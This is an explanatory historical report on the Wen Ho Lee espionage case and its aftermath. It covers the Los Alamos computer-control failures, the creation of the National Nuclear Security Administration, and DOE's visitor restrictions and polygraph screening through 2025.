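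Senator Arlen Specter's *Report on the Investigation of Espionage Allegations Against Dr. Wen Ho Lee*, issued in March 2000, recommended that protecting secrets take precedence over preserving an investigation. Under this proposal, the head of the affected agency would have to respond in writing, and any disagreement would go to the National Counterintelligence Policy Board. In December 2000, Congress passed the Counterintelligence Reform Act, which changed the procedures for espionage investigations.

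On 23 December 1998 a DOE contractor gave Lee a lie-detector test and reported that he had passed. DOE's polygraph manager and the FBI later examined the charts and rejected that conclusion, but for several weeks the FBI had believed its main suspect was cleared. On 5 March 1999 Lee signed a form allowing agents to search his office. Two days later interrogators who wanted to leave him "in despair" referred to electrocution, which the review team called inappropriate and threatening. He lost his job that month.

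*Statement of Assistant Director John E. Collingwood* attributes Lee's indictment to the FBI's persistence. But the search that led to the indictment depended on Lee's consent, which agents obtained after almost three years. Senators Fred Thompson and Joseph Lieberman reviewed the investigation in August 1999 and said that DOE, the FBI and the Justice Department shared the blame.

### What Lee had copied

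The agents found a notebook in Lee's office that contained a printed list of computer files. Los Alamos scientists recognised some of the names as weapons codes that should not have been on the open network. Lee had deleted the files in January and February 1999, but staff restored the list from back-up tapes.

According to the indictment, as summarized by the Attorney General's Review Team, Lee gathered secret files into 19 large archives in 1993 and 1994 and moved them to the open network. He copied 17 of the archives onto nine tapes and in 1997 copied six more files onto a tenth. Investigators could not find seven of the tapes, including the one from 1997. The files included source codes, which are programs that simulate how a nuclear weapon works, and "input decks", which describe a particular weapon's materials and shape.

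Stephen Younger, who ran weapons work at Los Alamos, testified that the tapes provided a complete ability to design nuclear weapons. He thought they could change the global strategic balance if they fell into the wrong hands and someone there knew how to use them. Sources disagree about how sensitive the laboratory considered the files before the case began. The Congressional Research Service notes that the information was not classified at the time, but the indictment described it as secret and confidential Restricted Data, and the review team said that Lee had to remove a classified marker before he could move the files.

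### How the computer controls failed

Because Lee had a Q clearance and worked on weapons codes, the controls let him read the files but were supposed to keep them on the classified side. Los Alamos divided its computing into four colour-coded sections, from open green to secure red, according to Route Fifty's *FBI uses computer forensics in case against Lee* (2000). Users could move files from red to green only through a computer called Machine C, which rejected anything marked as classified. But users could change the marking themselves, the kind of weakness that DOE's inspectors had reported in 1986.

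The laboratory also had a monitoring system that built a profile of each user's normal behaviour and reported anything unusual. In August 1993 it flagged Lee for moving a large number of files, but nobody asked him why. The laboratory was reorganising its file storage at the time, so many people were moving files, and one investigator had to handle thousands of reports a year. A transfer from the secure side to the open side did not trigger a report unless something else about it, such as the quantity or the time of day, was unusual.

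Logs of file transfers went back to 1993. A laboratory specialist estimated that writing a program to search them for Lee's name would have taken between a week and two months. But someone would first have had to suspect Lee of misusing the computers, and the FBI was looking for the source of a leak that had happened years earlier.

By January 1995 the laboratory had physically separated the two storage systems, which closed the route Lee had used. But it still could not prevent a user on the secure side from copying a file directly onto a portable tape, as Lee did in 1997 while the FBI was investigating him.

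The files Lee had already moved stayed on the open network until early 1999. Anyone with his identity number and password could have reached them over the internet. Lee logged in from Taiwan in 1998 and downloaded two unclassified files from one of the archives. The FBI could not tell from the logs whether he or anyone else had downloaded classified files the same way.

Physical security worked better once DOE finally withdrew Lee's access. A U.S. Senate hearing record includes a table of his failed attempts to re-enter X Division.

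### Jail, a plea and an apology

On 10 December 1999 the Justice Department indicted Lee on 59 felony counts of mishandling weapons information but did not charge him with espionage. He spent the next nine months in jail without bail. CSIS, a Washington think tank, says he was held in solitary confinement.

The government then dropped 58 of the counts, and Lee pleaded guilty to the remaining one. Chief Judge James Parker held the plea hearing on 13 September 2000 (U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, *Transcript of Proceedings*, 2000). He sentenced Lee to 278 days, one day less than Lee had already served, according to ABC News' *Wen Ho Lee Freed After Guilty Plea*. Parker apologised to Lee for the "unfair manner" in which the executive branch had held him and said that its top decision-makers had embarrassed the nation.

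In The New York Times' *Statement of Judge In Los Alamos Case* (2000), Parker told Lee that he deserved to be punished for the serious crime he had admitted. But he thought Lee had already been punished harshly by the severe conditions of his detention before trial and the loss of some of his rights as a citizen.

The government defended the prosecution. According to a U.S. Department of Justice transcript, Reno told reporters that she regretted the judge's view but had acted on the evidence and the law. The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer reported that she and Freeh told a Senate hearing that a jury would have convicted Lee on every count. They said they had settled because a trial might have exposed secrets, according to Democracy Now!'s *Wen Ho Lee New York Times*. In the Senate Intelligence Committee, a senator worried about the gap between the charges and the sentence but insisted that Lee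 had stolen weapons data.

Salon (2000) reported that President Clinton found the case "quite troubling" because the government had called Lee a terrible risk one day and agreed to a far more modest charge the next. *No Defense*, in The Nation, suggested that defence lawyers might have accepted the same single count before the indictment. If so, the government gained little by keeping Lee in jail for nine months.

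### What the tapes could not prove about espionage

The tapes were not the source of the W-88 leak, since the Chinese document was reportedly about five years older than the first transfers in the indictment. CSIS says no evidence linked Lee to the warhead's design. The logs and missing tapes leave open whether anyone else ever saw the copied codes. Lee said he had made the copies as back-ups in case the laboratory lost his files. The plea agreement required him to explain to the government why he had made them and what he had done with them.

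The government treated Peter Lee, who had confessed to leaking laser-fusion research, differently. The FBI investigated him for seven years, and he too made a plea bargain, partly because the Navy did not want his submarine-detection research discussed in open court. His lawyer said he was not a spy and had made mistakes while trying to help Chinese colleagues and improve his own reputation. He served his year in a halfway house, while Wen Ho Lee, who had not been shown to have passed anything on, spent nine months in a cell. Better computer controls might have stopped Wen Ho Lee, but not Peter Lee, who had worked from memory.

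## Deciding who is in charge of security: the creation of the NNSA

For more than a year after the FBI said DOE could withdraw Wen Ho Lee's access to weapons secrets, nobody at the department decided to do so. Warren Rudman's panel of presidential advisers reported in June 1999 that such lapses were normal at DOE and that the department could not fix them by itself. The panel recommended a new agency to run the nuclear weapons complex, and by October Congress had created one, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA).

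### The Rudman panel's argument

The panel called its report *Science at its Best, Security at its Worst*. Rudman's colleagues were a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, the physicist Sidney Drell and a former chairman of Goldman Sachs. They borrowed staff from the CIA, the FBI and the Defense Department, and visited five weapons sites. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board had never written a report for the public in its more than 35 years, and the panel avoided official language.

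The panel had little time in its 90 days to study how a new agency would work. It admitted that it had not fully explored the role of DOE's field offices but still recommended cutting the laboratories' ties with them.

The panel's main complaint was that DOE lacked accountability. The department had added so many layers of management that scores of officials claimed some responsibility for security and none had enough to make a difference. Congress had contributed to the confusion, since DOE answered to at least 18 committees and paid for jobs in more than 50 congressional districts. Rudman later told senators that a broken lock on a door protecting sensitive nuclear information had taken 35 months to repair.

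Energy Secretary Bill Richardson was already reorganising the department. In April 1999 he made each of the 11 field offices answer to a single programme office at headquarters. In May he announced a central security office and a separate office to inspect its work. Eugene Habiger, a retired general, became the department's "security czar".

The panel praised Richardson's energy but doubted that his changes would last. Habiger would need approval from a council of senior managers before he could issue policy. He did not sit on the council, and most of its members ran the programmes that his policies would affect. It was also unclear whether he would control the more than $800 million that DOE supposedly spent each year on security for its weapons work. Even after Richardson had shut down the laboratories' classified computers for weeks, an employee could still copy weapons secrets to a tape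 and walk out with it.

The panel worried most that Richardson's successor as Secretary, who would not have lived through the scandal, might care less about security. It therefore wanted Congress to put the new structure into law, so that only another act of Congress could change it.

The panel proposed two versions of a new agency. A semi-autonomous agency would stay inside DOE, but its director would report only to the Secretary. The panel's models for this version were the National Security Agency in the Defense Department and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration in the Commerce Department. An independent agency, like NASA, would report to the President. Either way, the agency would have its own budget, lawyers, personnel staff and inspector general, as well as its own heads of security and counterintelligence. The director would serve at least five years, and only the President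 could remove him. Security officers would work in every line office, answering to the local manager day to day and to the security chief on policy. If the two disagreed, the director would decide.

The panel said either version could work and ruled out only a transfer to the Defense Department. It also warned that reorganisation would almost certainly not be enough unless the staff's attitude to security changed too.

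### Richardson, Domenici and the critics

The government had considered much the same choices before. In 1976 officials weighed moving the weapons laboratories to the Defense Department, making them a separate agency or leaving them where they were, and Congress chose the last option. In the mid-1980s Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner pushed for a move to the Defense Department. The Reagan administration headed them off by appointing a panel, and the laboratories were not moved.

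By the summer of 1999 there were four main proposals.

| Proposal | Main supporters | Who would oversee the weapons laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| A new under secretary within DOE | Richardson | The Secretary, through the existing department |
| A semi-autonomous agency within DOE | Senators Pete Domenici and Jon Kyl; the Rudman panel | An agency head who reported only to the Secretary |
| An independent agency | The Rudman panel, as its alternative | An agency head who reported to the President |
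| Breaking up DOE | Senator Rod Grams and Representative Todd Tiahrt | The Defense Department |

Clinton did not choose between them when Rudman delivered the report. In *Statement on the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board Report on Security*, Clinton (1999) promised on 15 June to review the report's proposals carefully and pointed to what his administration had already done.

Richardson had already said he would recommend a veto of a bill to reorganise his department. On 22 June he and Rudman testified at a joint hearing of four Senate committees, with more than a third of the Senate represented. *Big Changes in Store for DOE Weapons Labs* (1999), from the American Institute of Physics, reports that Richardson was less combative than he had been two weeks earlier but still wanted a new under secretary rather than a separate agency. He asked the senators not to "build a Berlin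 Wall" between science and defence work at the laboratories. Rudman replied that this was why the panel had not recommended full independence.

Richardson's concern had some basis, because the weapons laboratories also did civilian research and the same scientists might work on both. A separate weapons agency would have to arrange to share people, buildings and computers with the rest of DOE. But concern about civilian science could also become a reason to change nothing, and most senators seemed to have lost patience.

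The sharpest criticism of the compromise came from people who thought it would weaken federal control. In *Improving Security at the Department of Energy's Weapons Labs*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Utt (1999) argued that a semi-autonomous agency would free the laboratories from the oversight they needed. He wanted to move them to the Defense Department. He also complained that most of the debate had taken place in committees with an interest in protecting the laboratories, and Domenici did represent New Mexico, home of Los Alamos and Sandia. Utt exaggerated when he said the bill would have the laboratories reform themselves, because it put them under a federal administrator. But it was reasonable to ask who would supervise the contractors from day to day.

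Utt also quoted two specialists who had testified to Congress. Donald Kettl, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, said the proposal "misdiagnoses the problem" and would not strengthen DOE's links with its field operations. Victor Rezendes of GAO called the various plans piecemeal and warned that reorganising the weapons work alone could have unintended consequences.

Richardson had opposed the Domenici–Kyl plan, but he reluctantly accepted it in early July after the White House made clear that it did not necessarily support him. But in August, when the plan's details went into the annual defence bill, he said he would recommend a veto. House and Senate negotiators dropped a requirement for the President to report on whether DOE should keep its nuclear weapons work, a question that the House Select Committee had asked Congress to consider. Congress passed the bill in September.

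### What the law set up

Title XXXII of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2000 created the NNSA as a "separately organized agency" within DOE. It took over DOE's work on nuclear weapons, on stopping their spread, and on the reactors that power Navy ships. Its administrator is also an under secretary of energy and has a deputy for each of those three areas.

The most unusual part of the law limits who may give orders. According to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2007), the Secretary and Deputy Secretary of Energy may set policy for the agency and direct it through the administrator, but no other DOE official may direct an NNSA employee. DOE's security chief, for example, could draft a rule for the Secretary to issue, but could not order the NNSA's security officers at Livermore to carry it out. The restriction also covers employees of the contractors that run the laboratories.

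The bill gave the agency its own offices for security, counterintelligence, legal affairs, personnel, procurement, legislative affairs and public affairs, and a separate budget request. It also allowed the administrator to hire up to 300 scientists, engineers and technical staff outside the usual civil service rules.

Congress made an odd choice in giving the NNSA its own counterintelligence office. Less than two years earlier, Clinton's directive had put counterintelligence under one office at DOE, and the new office was responsible for many of the same laboratories.

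### Officials with two jobs

Clinton signed the defence act on 5 October 1999 but objected to its treatment of DOE. In his signing statement he told Richardson to carry out the administrator's duties himself until further notice and to use his power to give DOE officials second posts in the new agency. The heads of DOE's security and counterintelligence offices could then also hold the matching jobs at the NNSA.

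Appointing DOE officials to NNSA posts as well largely defeated the ban on outside direction, because they could give the agency's staff orders as NNSA officials that they could not give as DOE officials. Clinton's supporters could argue that the arrangement kept experienced people in charge during the change and made disputes between DOE and the NNSA less likely. Members of Congress who had written the law saw it as evasion.

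Representatives Mac Thornberry and Ellen Tauscher sat on a special House panel that issued critical reports on the reorganisation in February and October 2000. The NNSA opened on 1 March 2000, with Energy Secretary Bill Richardson still acting as its head. In June the Senate confirmed its first administrator, John Gordon, an Air Force general who had been deputy director of the CIA. Later that year Congress barred officials from holding posts in both the NNSA and the rest of the Energy Department.

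DOE's plan for setting up the agency, issued in January 2000, was also vague about what autonomy meant. GAO's auditors later found that it did not contain the phrase "separately organized agency".

### Seven years on

The NNSA made one of the changes that Rudman's panel had wanted. In December 2002 it abolished its operations offices in New Mexico, Nevada and California, which had stood between headquarters and the sites. It strengthened the small site offices that oversaw each contractor and cut its staff by about 17 per cent by the end of fiscal 2004. The reorganisation shortened the chain of command, but it came more than two years after the agency opened and left much of the oversight to the site offices.

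A House subcommittee asked GAO in 2004 to review how well the NNSA was working. GAO's auditors interviewed current and former officials, including the first two administrators, and compared ten years of security ratings. They reported on 31 January 2007 that the NNSA still could not show that it was meeting all its security objectives at all its sites. Inspectors had found weaknesses in physical security at several sites and in computer security across the agency.

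GAO traced the problems to four causes. The NNSA had had four security chiefs, who often served in an acting capacity and reported to different levels of management. Its site offices were short of security staff. The Los Alamos office, for instance, was supposed to have 18 people overseeing the contractor's security but had nine. The agency did not train its security officials well enough, and the Los Alamos office received no training money for fiscal 2006. Finally, DOE's database of security faults was incomplete, so officials who believed that security had improved could not prove it.

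GAO also found that almost seven years after the NNSA opened, it and DOE had no agreed procedures for working together. DOE had promised to issue purchasing rules for the NNSA but did not, and then blocked the agency's attempt to write its own. The two chief information officers could not agree on who was responsible for what. DOE's lawyers, of whom there were 277 compared with 35 at the NNSA, held up a process for approving NNSA procedures because they thought the agency should be treated like any other part of the department.

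The worst dispute was over counterintelligence, which Congress had split between DOE and the NNSA in 1999. DOE wanted to focus on investigating breaches, while the NNSA wanted to prevent them. Samuel Bodman, Energy Secretary from 2005, said the arrangement had "one staff and two sets of bosses". In 2006 Congress put the work back under a single DOE office.

### The dismissal of Linton Brooks

Linton Brooks, a former arms-control negotiator who had run the NNSA since 2002, resigned at Bodman's request in January 2007, before GAO published its review. A few months earlier, the authorities had found that classified documents had been stolen from Los Alamos.

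His temporary successor, D'Agostino (2007), told a House subcommittee in *Testimony on "Security at Los Alamos National Laboratory"* that he had the job largely because Bodman was dissatisfied with progress on management and security, notably at Los Alamos. He had already replaced the head of the federal site office there and threatened to reopen the laboratory's contract to bidding.

D'Agostino also described improvements that had come out of earlier reviews. In 2005 a retired admiral, Richard Mies, had made more than 100 recommendations on the agency's security. The NNSA had since created a headquarters office to inspect the sites, set up formal training and replaced several federal security directors. These changes addressed the faults that GAO listed, but most were too recent to judge. Physical and computer security still came under different senior officials, although the theft of documents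 had involved both.

Brooks's departure showed the limits of the agency's independence. The Rudman panel had wanted a director whom only the President could remove. In practice, an Energy Secretary who lost confidence in the administrator could end his career at the agency. But the departure also meant that someone had been held accountable for a security failure, which the panel had said almost never happened.

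### Was the autonomy real, and would it have helped?

The two main explanations for the agency's difficulties came up at the hearing where GAO presented its review. The hearing record is in the House Armed Services Committee's *The Department of Energy's Implementation of the National Nuclear Security Administration Act* (2008).

Tauscher, who chaired the hearing, said that DOE had never allowed the agency the independence that Congress intended, so it was not credible to say that the law had failed. Gene Aloise of GAO agreed that DOE had never fully implemented the law. He did not think Congress needed to make the NNSA fully independent, although the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had recently suggested this. He thought DOE and the NNSA could make the law work if they settled who was responsible for what.

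Bodman thought the law itself got in the way. It stopped him from delegating authority over the NNSA to anyone below his deputy, and left him with two general counsels, two congressional offices and two public affairs offices. He had been deputy secretary at the Commerce and Treasury departments, which also contained large separate agencies. He pointed out that no such ban on delegation applied to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, one of the Rudman panel's models.

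But when Tauscher asked whether more authority would have let him prevent the recent breaches, Bodman said no. He blamed the "arrogance" of scientists at Los Alamos and did not ask Congress to change the law. His answer weakens his case against the law, since he could not connect its restrictions to the security failures over which Brooks had lost his job.

The case for more independence is also weaker because the NNSA could have appointed a permanent security chief, trained its inspectors and given Los Alamos more staff without settling its quarrels with DOE, although it needed money for some of this. James Noel, who worked on the GAO review, said that federal officials at Los Alamos had an office across a ravine from the laboratory and too often stayed on their own side. Making headquarters more independent would not have brought them to the laboratory more often.

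The dispute had one clear link to a loss of secrets. According to Noel, the theft from Los Alamos exposed failures at every level, including that the two chief information officers had not worked together on a policy for portable memory devices. Bodman went too far in saying that the organisational and security problems were unconnected.

The Navy's reactor programme, which was part of the NNSA, shows that a largely independent organisation could work inside DOE. Bodman said it was so competent that he spent no time worrying about it. But it had run itself in much the same way before 1999. Bodman thought it had earned its independence through good performance, and the Alabama congressman Terry Everett noted that it had a military culture, unlike Los Alamos. A law probably could not have given the rest of the agency that record or that culture.

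The best-supported finding is that DOE never gave the NNSA the autonomy Congress wrote into law. The signing instructions, the implementation plan and the disputes over purchasing all support this. This lack of autonomy explains much of the wasted effort in Washington, but less about security at the laboratories, where the agency had too few capable people close to the work. Kettl was right in 1999 that the link to field operations mattered, and the reorganisation took years to address it. Nobody can say how a fully independent agency would have performed, because Congress never created one.

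### The Augustine–Mies panel and the agency today

Congress later commissioned another review, which reported in late 2014. Mies led it with Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, the company that ran Sandia. Their panel examined the management of the whole nuclear weapons enterprise, including costs and construction projects, so its conclusions are based on much more than security.

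The panel found that the 1999 reform had failed to produce the effective agency that Congress wanted. It agreed with Tauscher that the government had carried out the law badly, but rejected her proposal to separate the agency further. The panel thought the agency needed the backing of a Cabinet secretary to win money and attention, and that more independence would isolate it further. It recommended bringing the weapons work back fully under the Energy Secretary, with a strong director and a single set of support staff. It also proposed renaming DOE the Department of Energy and Nuclear Security.

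This was close to the arrangement Richardson had wanted in 1999, except that Augustine and Mies wanted the director to have clear authority over the weapons programme, including the power to overrule support offices such as purchasing and security. Richardson's security czar had needed approval from the managers he was supposed to supervise.

Congress did not adopt the new name or merge the NNSA back into the department. In 2026 the agency is still separately organised within DOE, and its administrator is an under secretary who reports to the Energy Secretary.

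## Restricting visitors and screening staff in an open research culture

While Congress and DOE argued over who should run the weapons laboratories, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson tightened their security rules. From 1999 DOE halted work for security training, made it harder for foreign scientists to visit and gave lie-detector tests to staff in its most sensitive programmes. Scientists objected most strongly to the tests. A national study later supported much of their case, but DOE did not reduce the testing until 2006.

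### Pauses and permissions

Pausing work was the quickest measure Richardson could order. In the spring of 1999 he stopped work on classified computers at all three weapons laboratories for weeks, and staff also stopped work that year for security training. The pauses did not single out anyone by nationality or ancestry, but they were temporary and did not close the gaps in computer security that the Rudman panel described in June.

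The rules on visitors affected fewer people. According to Physics World's *US nuclear labs step up security* (1999), by late May scientists from countries DOE classed as sensitive, such as China, India and Russia, needed special permission from Richardson to visit a laboratory. DOE also tightened the rules at its civilian laboratories. UPI (2002) reported that just after the Lee case, foreign scientists could not continue even unclassified research at places such as Fermilab, a physics laboratory in Illinois that does no weapons work.

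DOE also tried to control what its scientists told foreign colleagues. The National Academies' *Balancing Scientific Openness and National Security Controls at the Nuclear Weapons Laboratories* (1999) describes new guidance under which talking to a foreigner could count as an "export" of unclassified information. Under US export rules, giving certain technical data to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, even by email or at a workshop.

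John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary, examined the effects of these rules after Richardson asked him in October 2000 to lead a commission on science and security at the laboratories. In *Science and Security at Risk* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2002), he complained that nobody had properly defined the "sensitive" technologies that the export rules covered. Laboratory staff were cutting back on international work for fear of breaking a rule they could not interpret.

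The Rudman panel harshly criticised DOE's security but defended the visitor programme. It judged the contributions of some foreign researchers "all but irreplaceable", according to extracts in AIP's *Science and Security at the Weapons Labs* (1999). It wanted better checks on visitors and continued contact between the weapons laboratories and outside scientists.

GAO's 1988 review had shown that DOE had good reason to check visitors. But the best-documented losses did not involve visitors. Wen Ho Lee was an American citizen, and Peter Lee had passed on his laser research while he was in China. An Energy Secretary was also unlikely to judge a visiting chemist better than the laboratory and its counterintelligence officers could.

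### Lie-detector tests for thousands of staff

A polygraph, or lie detector, records a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks yes-or-no questions. The examiner treats a stronger reaction to questions about wrongdoing than to control questions as a sign of deception. DOE had long used polygraphs to investigate particular incidents. It first used them to screen staff, including people under no suspicion, in March 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009).

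Examiners asked about espionage, sabotage, terrorism, leaks of classified information, unauthorised foreign contacts and deliberate damage to government information or defence systems. DOE hoped the tests would deter leaks and give early warning of them. It also wanted to speed up interim clearances and offer employees under suspicion a quick way to clear themselves. By law, it could not punish someone for failing a test without making reasonable efforts to check by other means whether the person had answered truthfully.

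DOE and Congress repeatedly changed the number of people to be tested.

| Date | Decision | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | DOE starts screening staff in high-risk programmes | About 800 |
| August 1999 | DOE proposes adding contractor staff with access to its most sensitive information | 3,000 |
| Autumn 1999 | Congress makes the programme compulsory and expands it | 13,000 |
| December 1999 | Richardson says a smaller programme would be enough | 800 |
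| April 2003 | Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham proposes to keep screening | More than 20,000 |
| September 2003 | Abraham's deputy, Kyle McSlarrow, recommends a sharp cut | About 4,500 |
| October 2006 | DOE ends routine screening and tests for specific causes or at random | 2,000 to 2,500 in 2006–07 |

Richardson limited lie-detector tests to 800 people after some employees of the weapons laboratories protested. In 2000, Congress instead extended the tests to people with access to tightly restricted intelligence. According to the National Academies, it did so because of the Lee case. In that case, however, a lie-detector test had misled the FBI for several weeks.

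In 2000 the Redmond Panel, a group of experts convened by the House Intelligence Committee, called the polygraph an essential part of a wider counterintelligence programme. It found that many laboratory staff had a "very negative" attitude to the tests, with some objecting calmly and others irrationally. The panel thought that scientists in particular would distrust a technique less precise than the ones they used in their own work.

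### How a fairly accurate test can fail

In 2001 Congress told DOE to design a new polygraph programme that took account of a review then under way at the National Research Council. The reviewers, who published their findings in 2003, examined 57 studies of polygraph tests about specific incidents and found that the tests could tell lies from truth at rates well above chance but well below perfection. They found only one relevant field study on screening job applicants, and it was flawed.

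*The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, a 2003 National Research Council report, concluded that polygraph screening is almost certainly less accurate than polygraph testing about a particular incident. An examiner investigating a theft can ask whether someone took a certain disk, but an examiner screening staff has to ask whether the person has ever revealed classified information to someone unauthorised. A physicist who once answered a question too fully at a conference may not know whether the truthful answer is yes.

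Spies are also rare, so even an accurate test would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose DOE tested 20,000 people, 20 of them spies, with a polygraph that was right 90 per cent of the time for spies and loyal staff alike. That accuracy is within the 80 to 98 per cent range that the American Polygraph Association claims. The test would catch 18 spies and miss two, but it would also fail 1,998 of the 19,980 loyal employees. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people who failed would be a spy.

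The table below repeats the calculation with other assumptions.

| Assumption | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal staff who fail | Spies as a share of all who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 spies, test right 90% of the time | 18 | 2 | 1,998 | 0.9% |
| 20 spies, test right 98% of the time | About 20 | Fewer than 1 | About 400 | 4.7% |
| 2 spies, test right 90% of the time | About 2 | Fewer than 1 | About 2,000 | 0.1% |
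| 20 spies, stricter standard that fails 1% of loyal staff and 30% of spies | 6 | 14 | About 200 | 2.9% |

The last row shows the trade-off that worried the council. If examiners require stronger signs of deception, fewer loyal people fail but more spies pass. The reviewers called this "an unacceptable choice" and concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening staff. They also warned that people might learn to alter their reactions, which trained spies have the most reason to do.

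Supporters of screening can fairly reply that a failed test need only start an inquiry. In the first row, spies are about nine times as common among the people who failed as in the whole workforce, which is useful to an investigator. But investigators would still have to look into 2,016 people, and the FBI had assigned only one agent to the Lee case. A pass could also do harm. Senator Jeff Bingaman of New Mexico warned that an inaccurate test could create a false sense of confidence.

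The council accepted that the tests might deter spies and prompt people to admit to violations. According to a 1983 congressional study, the National Security Agency seemed to value them mainly for the admissions. The council pointed out that these benefits depend on people believing that the machine works. That belief was probably hard to sustain in a laboratory full of physicists, especially after the council published its findings.

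### DOE's retreat

Abraham at first proposed to leave the programme much as it was. In April 2003 he said that DOE used the polygraph together with other information and only to trigger further investigation, and he considered this compatible with the council's study. This was a reasonable response to the council's advice on how to treat a failed test, but it did not address the council's main objection to screening.

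Senator Pete Domenici, who had helped design the new nuclear agency, asked the department to reconsider. In September McSlarrow told Congress that he had recommended compulsory tests only for people with regular access to the most sensitive information. At a U.S. Senate hearing that year, one lawmaker welcomed the change but still saw a dangerous gap between the science and the policy.

DOE proposed a narrower rule in January 2005 and brought in the final one in October 2006. Under this rule, it would test people in five situations:

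- a counterintelligence evaluation suggested that they might have hidden contacts with a foreign power or be involved in similar activities;
- their DOE work involved another agency that required the test;
- an agency they were joining temporarily asked DOE to test them;
- DOE selected them for a random evaluation;
- DOE was investigating a specific incident.

DOE also had to record video and audio of each examination, and it could not deny someone access to secrets solely because of the result. DOE kept random tests partly because the National Research Council had suggested that they probably deterred spies better than tests at fixed intervals. The rule was still in force in February 2009.

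The narrower programme worried fewer loyal employees, and it used the polygraph mostly where there was a particular reason for suspicion or another agency insisted on it. It still included some people chosen at random, for whom false alarms remained a problem.

### Arrogant scientists or confusing rules

The Rudman panel and the Hamre commission explained the friction between scientists and security staff differently. Many officials told the Rudman panel, part of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, that the culture of the weapons laboratories made it harder for DOE to apply its security rules consistently, although they could not agree on how to define that culture. The trait they mentioned most was an arrogance that came from working in one of the world's most difficult fields. Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman also used the word "arrogance" about Los Alamos in 2007.

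The panel blamed administrators as well as scientists. It thought administrators with only a vague idea of a research project had little basis for judging which rules burdened it unreasonably. DOE's frequent changes of leadership made this worse.

Hamre's Commission on Science and Security reported in May 2002. Its 19 members came from science, defence, intelligence, law enforcement and universities. It found no dispute between the scientific and security communities that protecting national security information was important and that scientists needed outside contacts. They disagreed about which information needed protection, how much it needed and how to provide it.

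The commission blamed DOE's "continuing management dysfunction" and the lack of any department-wide method for deciding what to protect most. Its best example was sensitive unclassified information. The commission found no usable definition of this category and no agreement on how to control it, and the laboratories had begun to invent their own labels. Hamre thought security staff had come to distrust scientists and wanted detailed rules, while scientists thought the rules were meant more to prove compliance than to protect secrets.

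The polygraph dispute supports Hamre, since an official who dismissed the scientists' protests as arrogance would have missed a substantive objection. The scientists said the screening had little scientific basis, the National Research Council largely agreed, and DOE cut its programme to about a tenth of Abraham's original plan.

Confusing rules do not explain all of the security lapses. Before DOE's 1999 reforms, scientists had met foreign counterparts at a Holiday Inn to avoid their own laboratory's procedures. In its 1994 review of computer security, DOE blamed weak enforcement as well as poor training. Wen Ho Lee had to remove a classified marker before he could move his files, so he could hardly have misunderstood the rule.

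Hamre's account therefore explains the resistance after 1999 better than the carelessness before it. The Rudman panel was more accurate about the earlier period, when scientists had little reason to think anyone would enforce a rule they found inconvenient.

### Recruitment and departures

Physics World reported in May 1999 that several foreign-born researchers had turned down postdoctoral posts at Los Alamos, where more than half the postdoctoral researchers had been born abroad. The refusals were worrying for a laboratory so dependent on foreign-born researchers, but this early report covers one site and gives no exact number, so it does not establish that the new rules drove scientists away in large numbers.

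The only figures in Hamre's article, however, show that foreign students rose from 16 per cent of total staff at DOE's unclassified laboratories in 1996 to 19 per cent in 2000. The figures suggest that the restrictions did not empty these laboratories of foreign students, although most of the increase may have come before the 1999 rules. They also leave out the weapons laboratories, where Hamre thought the damage to morale was worst.

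Hamre wrote that the security measures had contributed to falling morale but did not say how many people had left. Neither he nor his commission's summary gave separate figures for Asian American staff. The visitor rules applied to foreigners and the lie-detector tests depended on a person's job, so neither formally singled out Asian Americans. But after the Lee case, an Asian American scientist could reasonably worry about how investigators would interpret a trip to China or a friendship with a visitor. That worry could affect recruitment without appearing in any count of visits or tests.

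### What scientists would cooperate with

Scientists accepted some strict controls. Marco Di Capua of Livermore, for instance, had defended advance approval for exchanges with Chinese weapons scientists. Participants knew beforehand what they could discuss, whereas the later rules on sensitive information and exports left this unclear.

Hamre drew a similar conclusion. He described a few sensitive "islands" in an "ocean" of unclassified research, and wanted DOE to guard the islands well instead of trying to protect the whole ocean. He was convinced that scientists would protect secrets if the procedures were clear and they had a say in them. This was an experienced official's opinion rather than a measured result, but the polygraph episode fits it. Domenici, a critic of the polygraph programme, praised DOE when it proposed to concentrate on people with access to the most sensitive information.

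The commission's recommendations followed the same idea:

- Laboratory directors should be responsible for both science and security, and answer strictly for both.
- A council chaired by the Deputy Secretary should bring scientists, security staff and counterintelligence officers together to write policy.
- DOE should use polygraphs mainly in investigations and only sparingly for screening, as the Defense Department did.
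- DOE should redefine its so-called zero-tolerance policy to leave room for reasoned judgement.
- Laboratory directors should be able to use their judgement on advance screening for unclassified visits, while DOE still collected sound data on the visitors.
- DOE should stop using its counterintelligence officers as security regulators.

The last recommendation was meant to keep scientists telling counterintelligence officers about odd questions and unexpected invitations. The officers need these reports, and scientists may be less willing to make them if the same officers can block their next collaboration.

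In *A Report of The Commission on Science and Security*, Anne Witkowsky, the commission's director, said that DOE claimed in June 2002 to have carried out many of the recommendations or to be doing so. She added that it was too early to measure any results. The polygraph rule took another four years, and counterintelligence remained split between DOE and the NNSA until 2006.

### The ban of 2025

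Twenty-five years after Richardson's rules, Congress replaced case-by-case permission with a ban on visitors from some countries. The House Armed Services Committee proposed barring Chinese and Russian citizens from nuclear weapons sites and the weapons laboratories in its version of the fiscal 2025 defence bill. The Biden administration objected in June 2024 that DOE already screened visitors for threats, according to ExchangeMonitor's *White House says proposed NDAA restriction on nuclear site visitors goes too far* (2024).

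Congress added Iran and North Korea to the ban. Ambrose (2024), writing for the American Institute of Physics, reported that it would apply to Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia from 15 April 2025, and that the Energy Secretary could waive it in individual cases.

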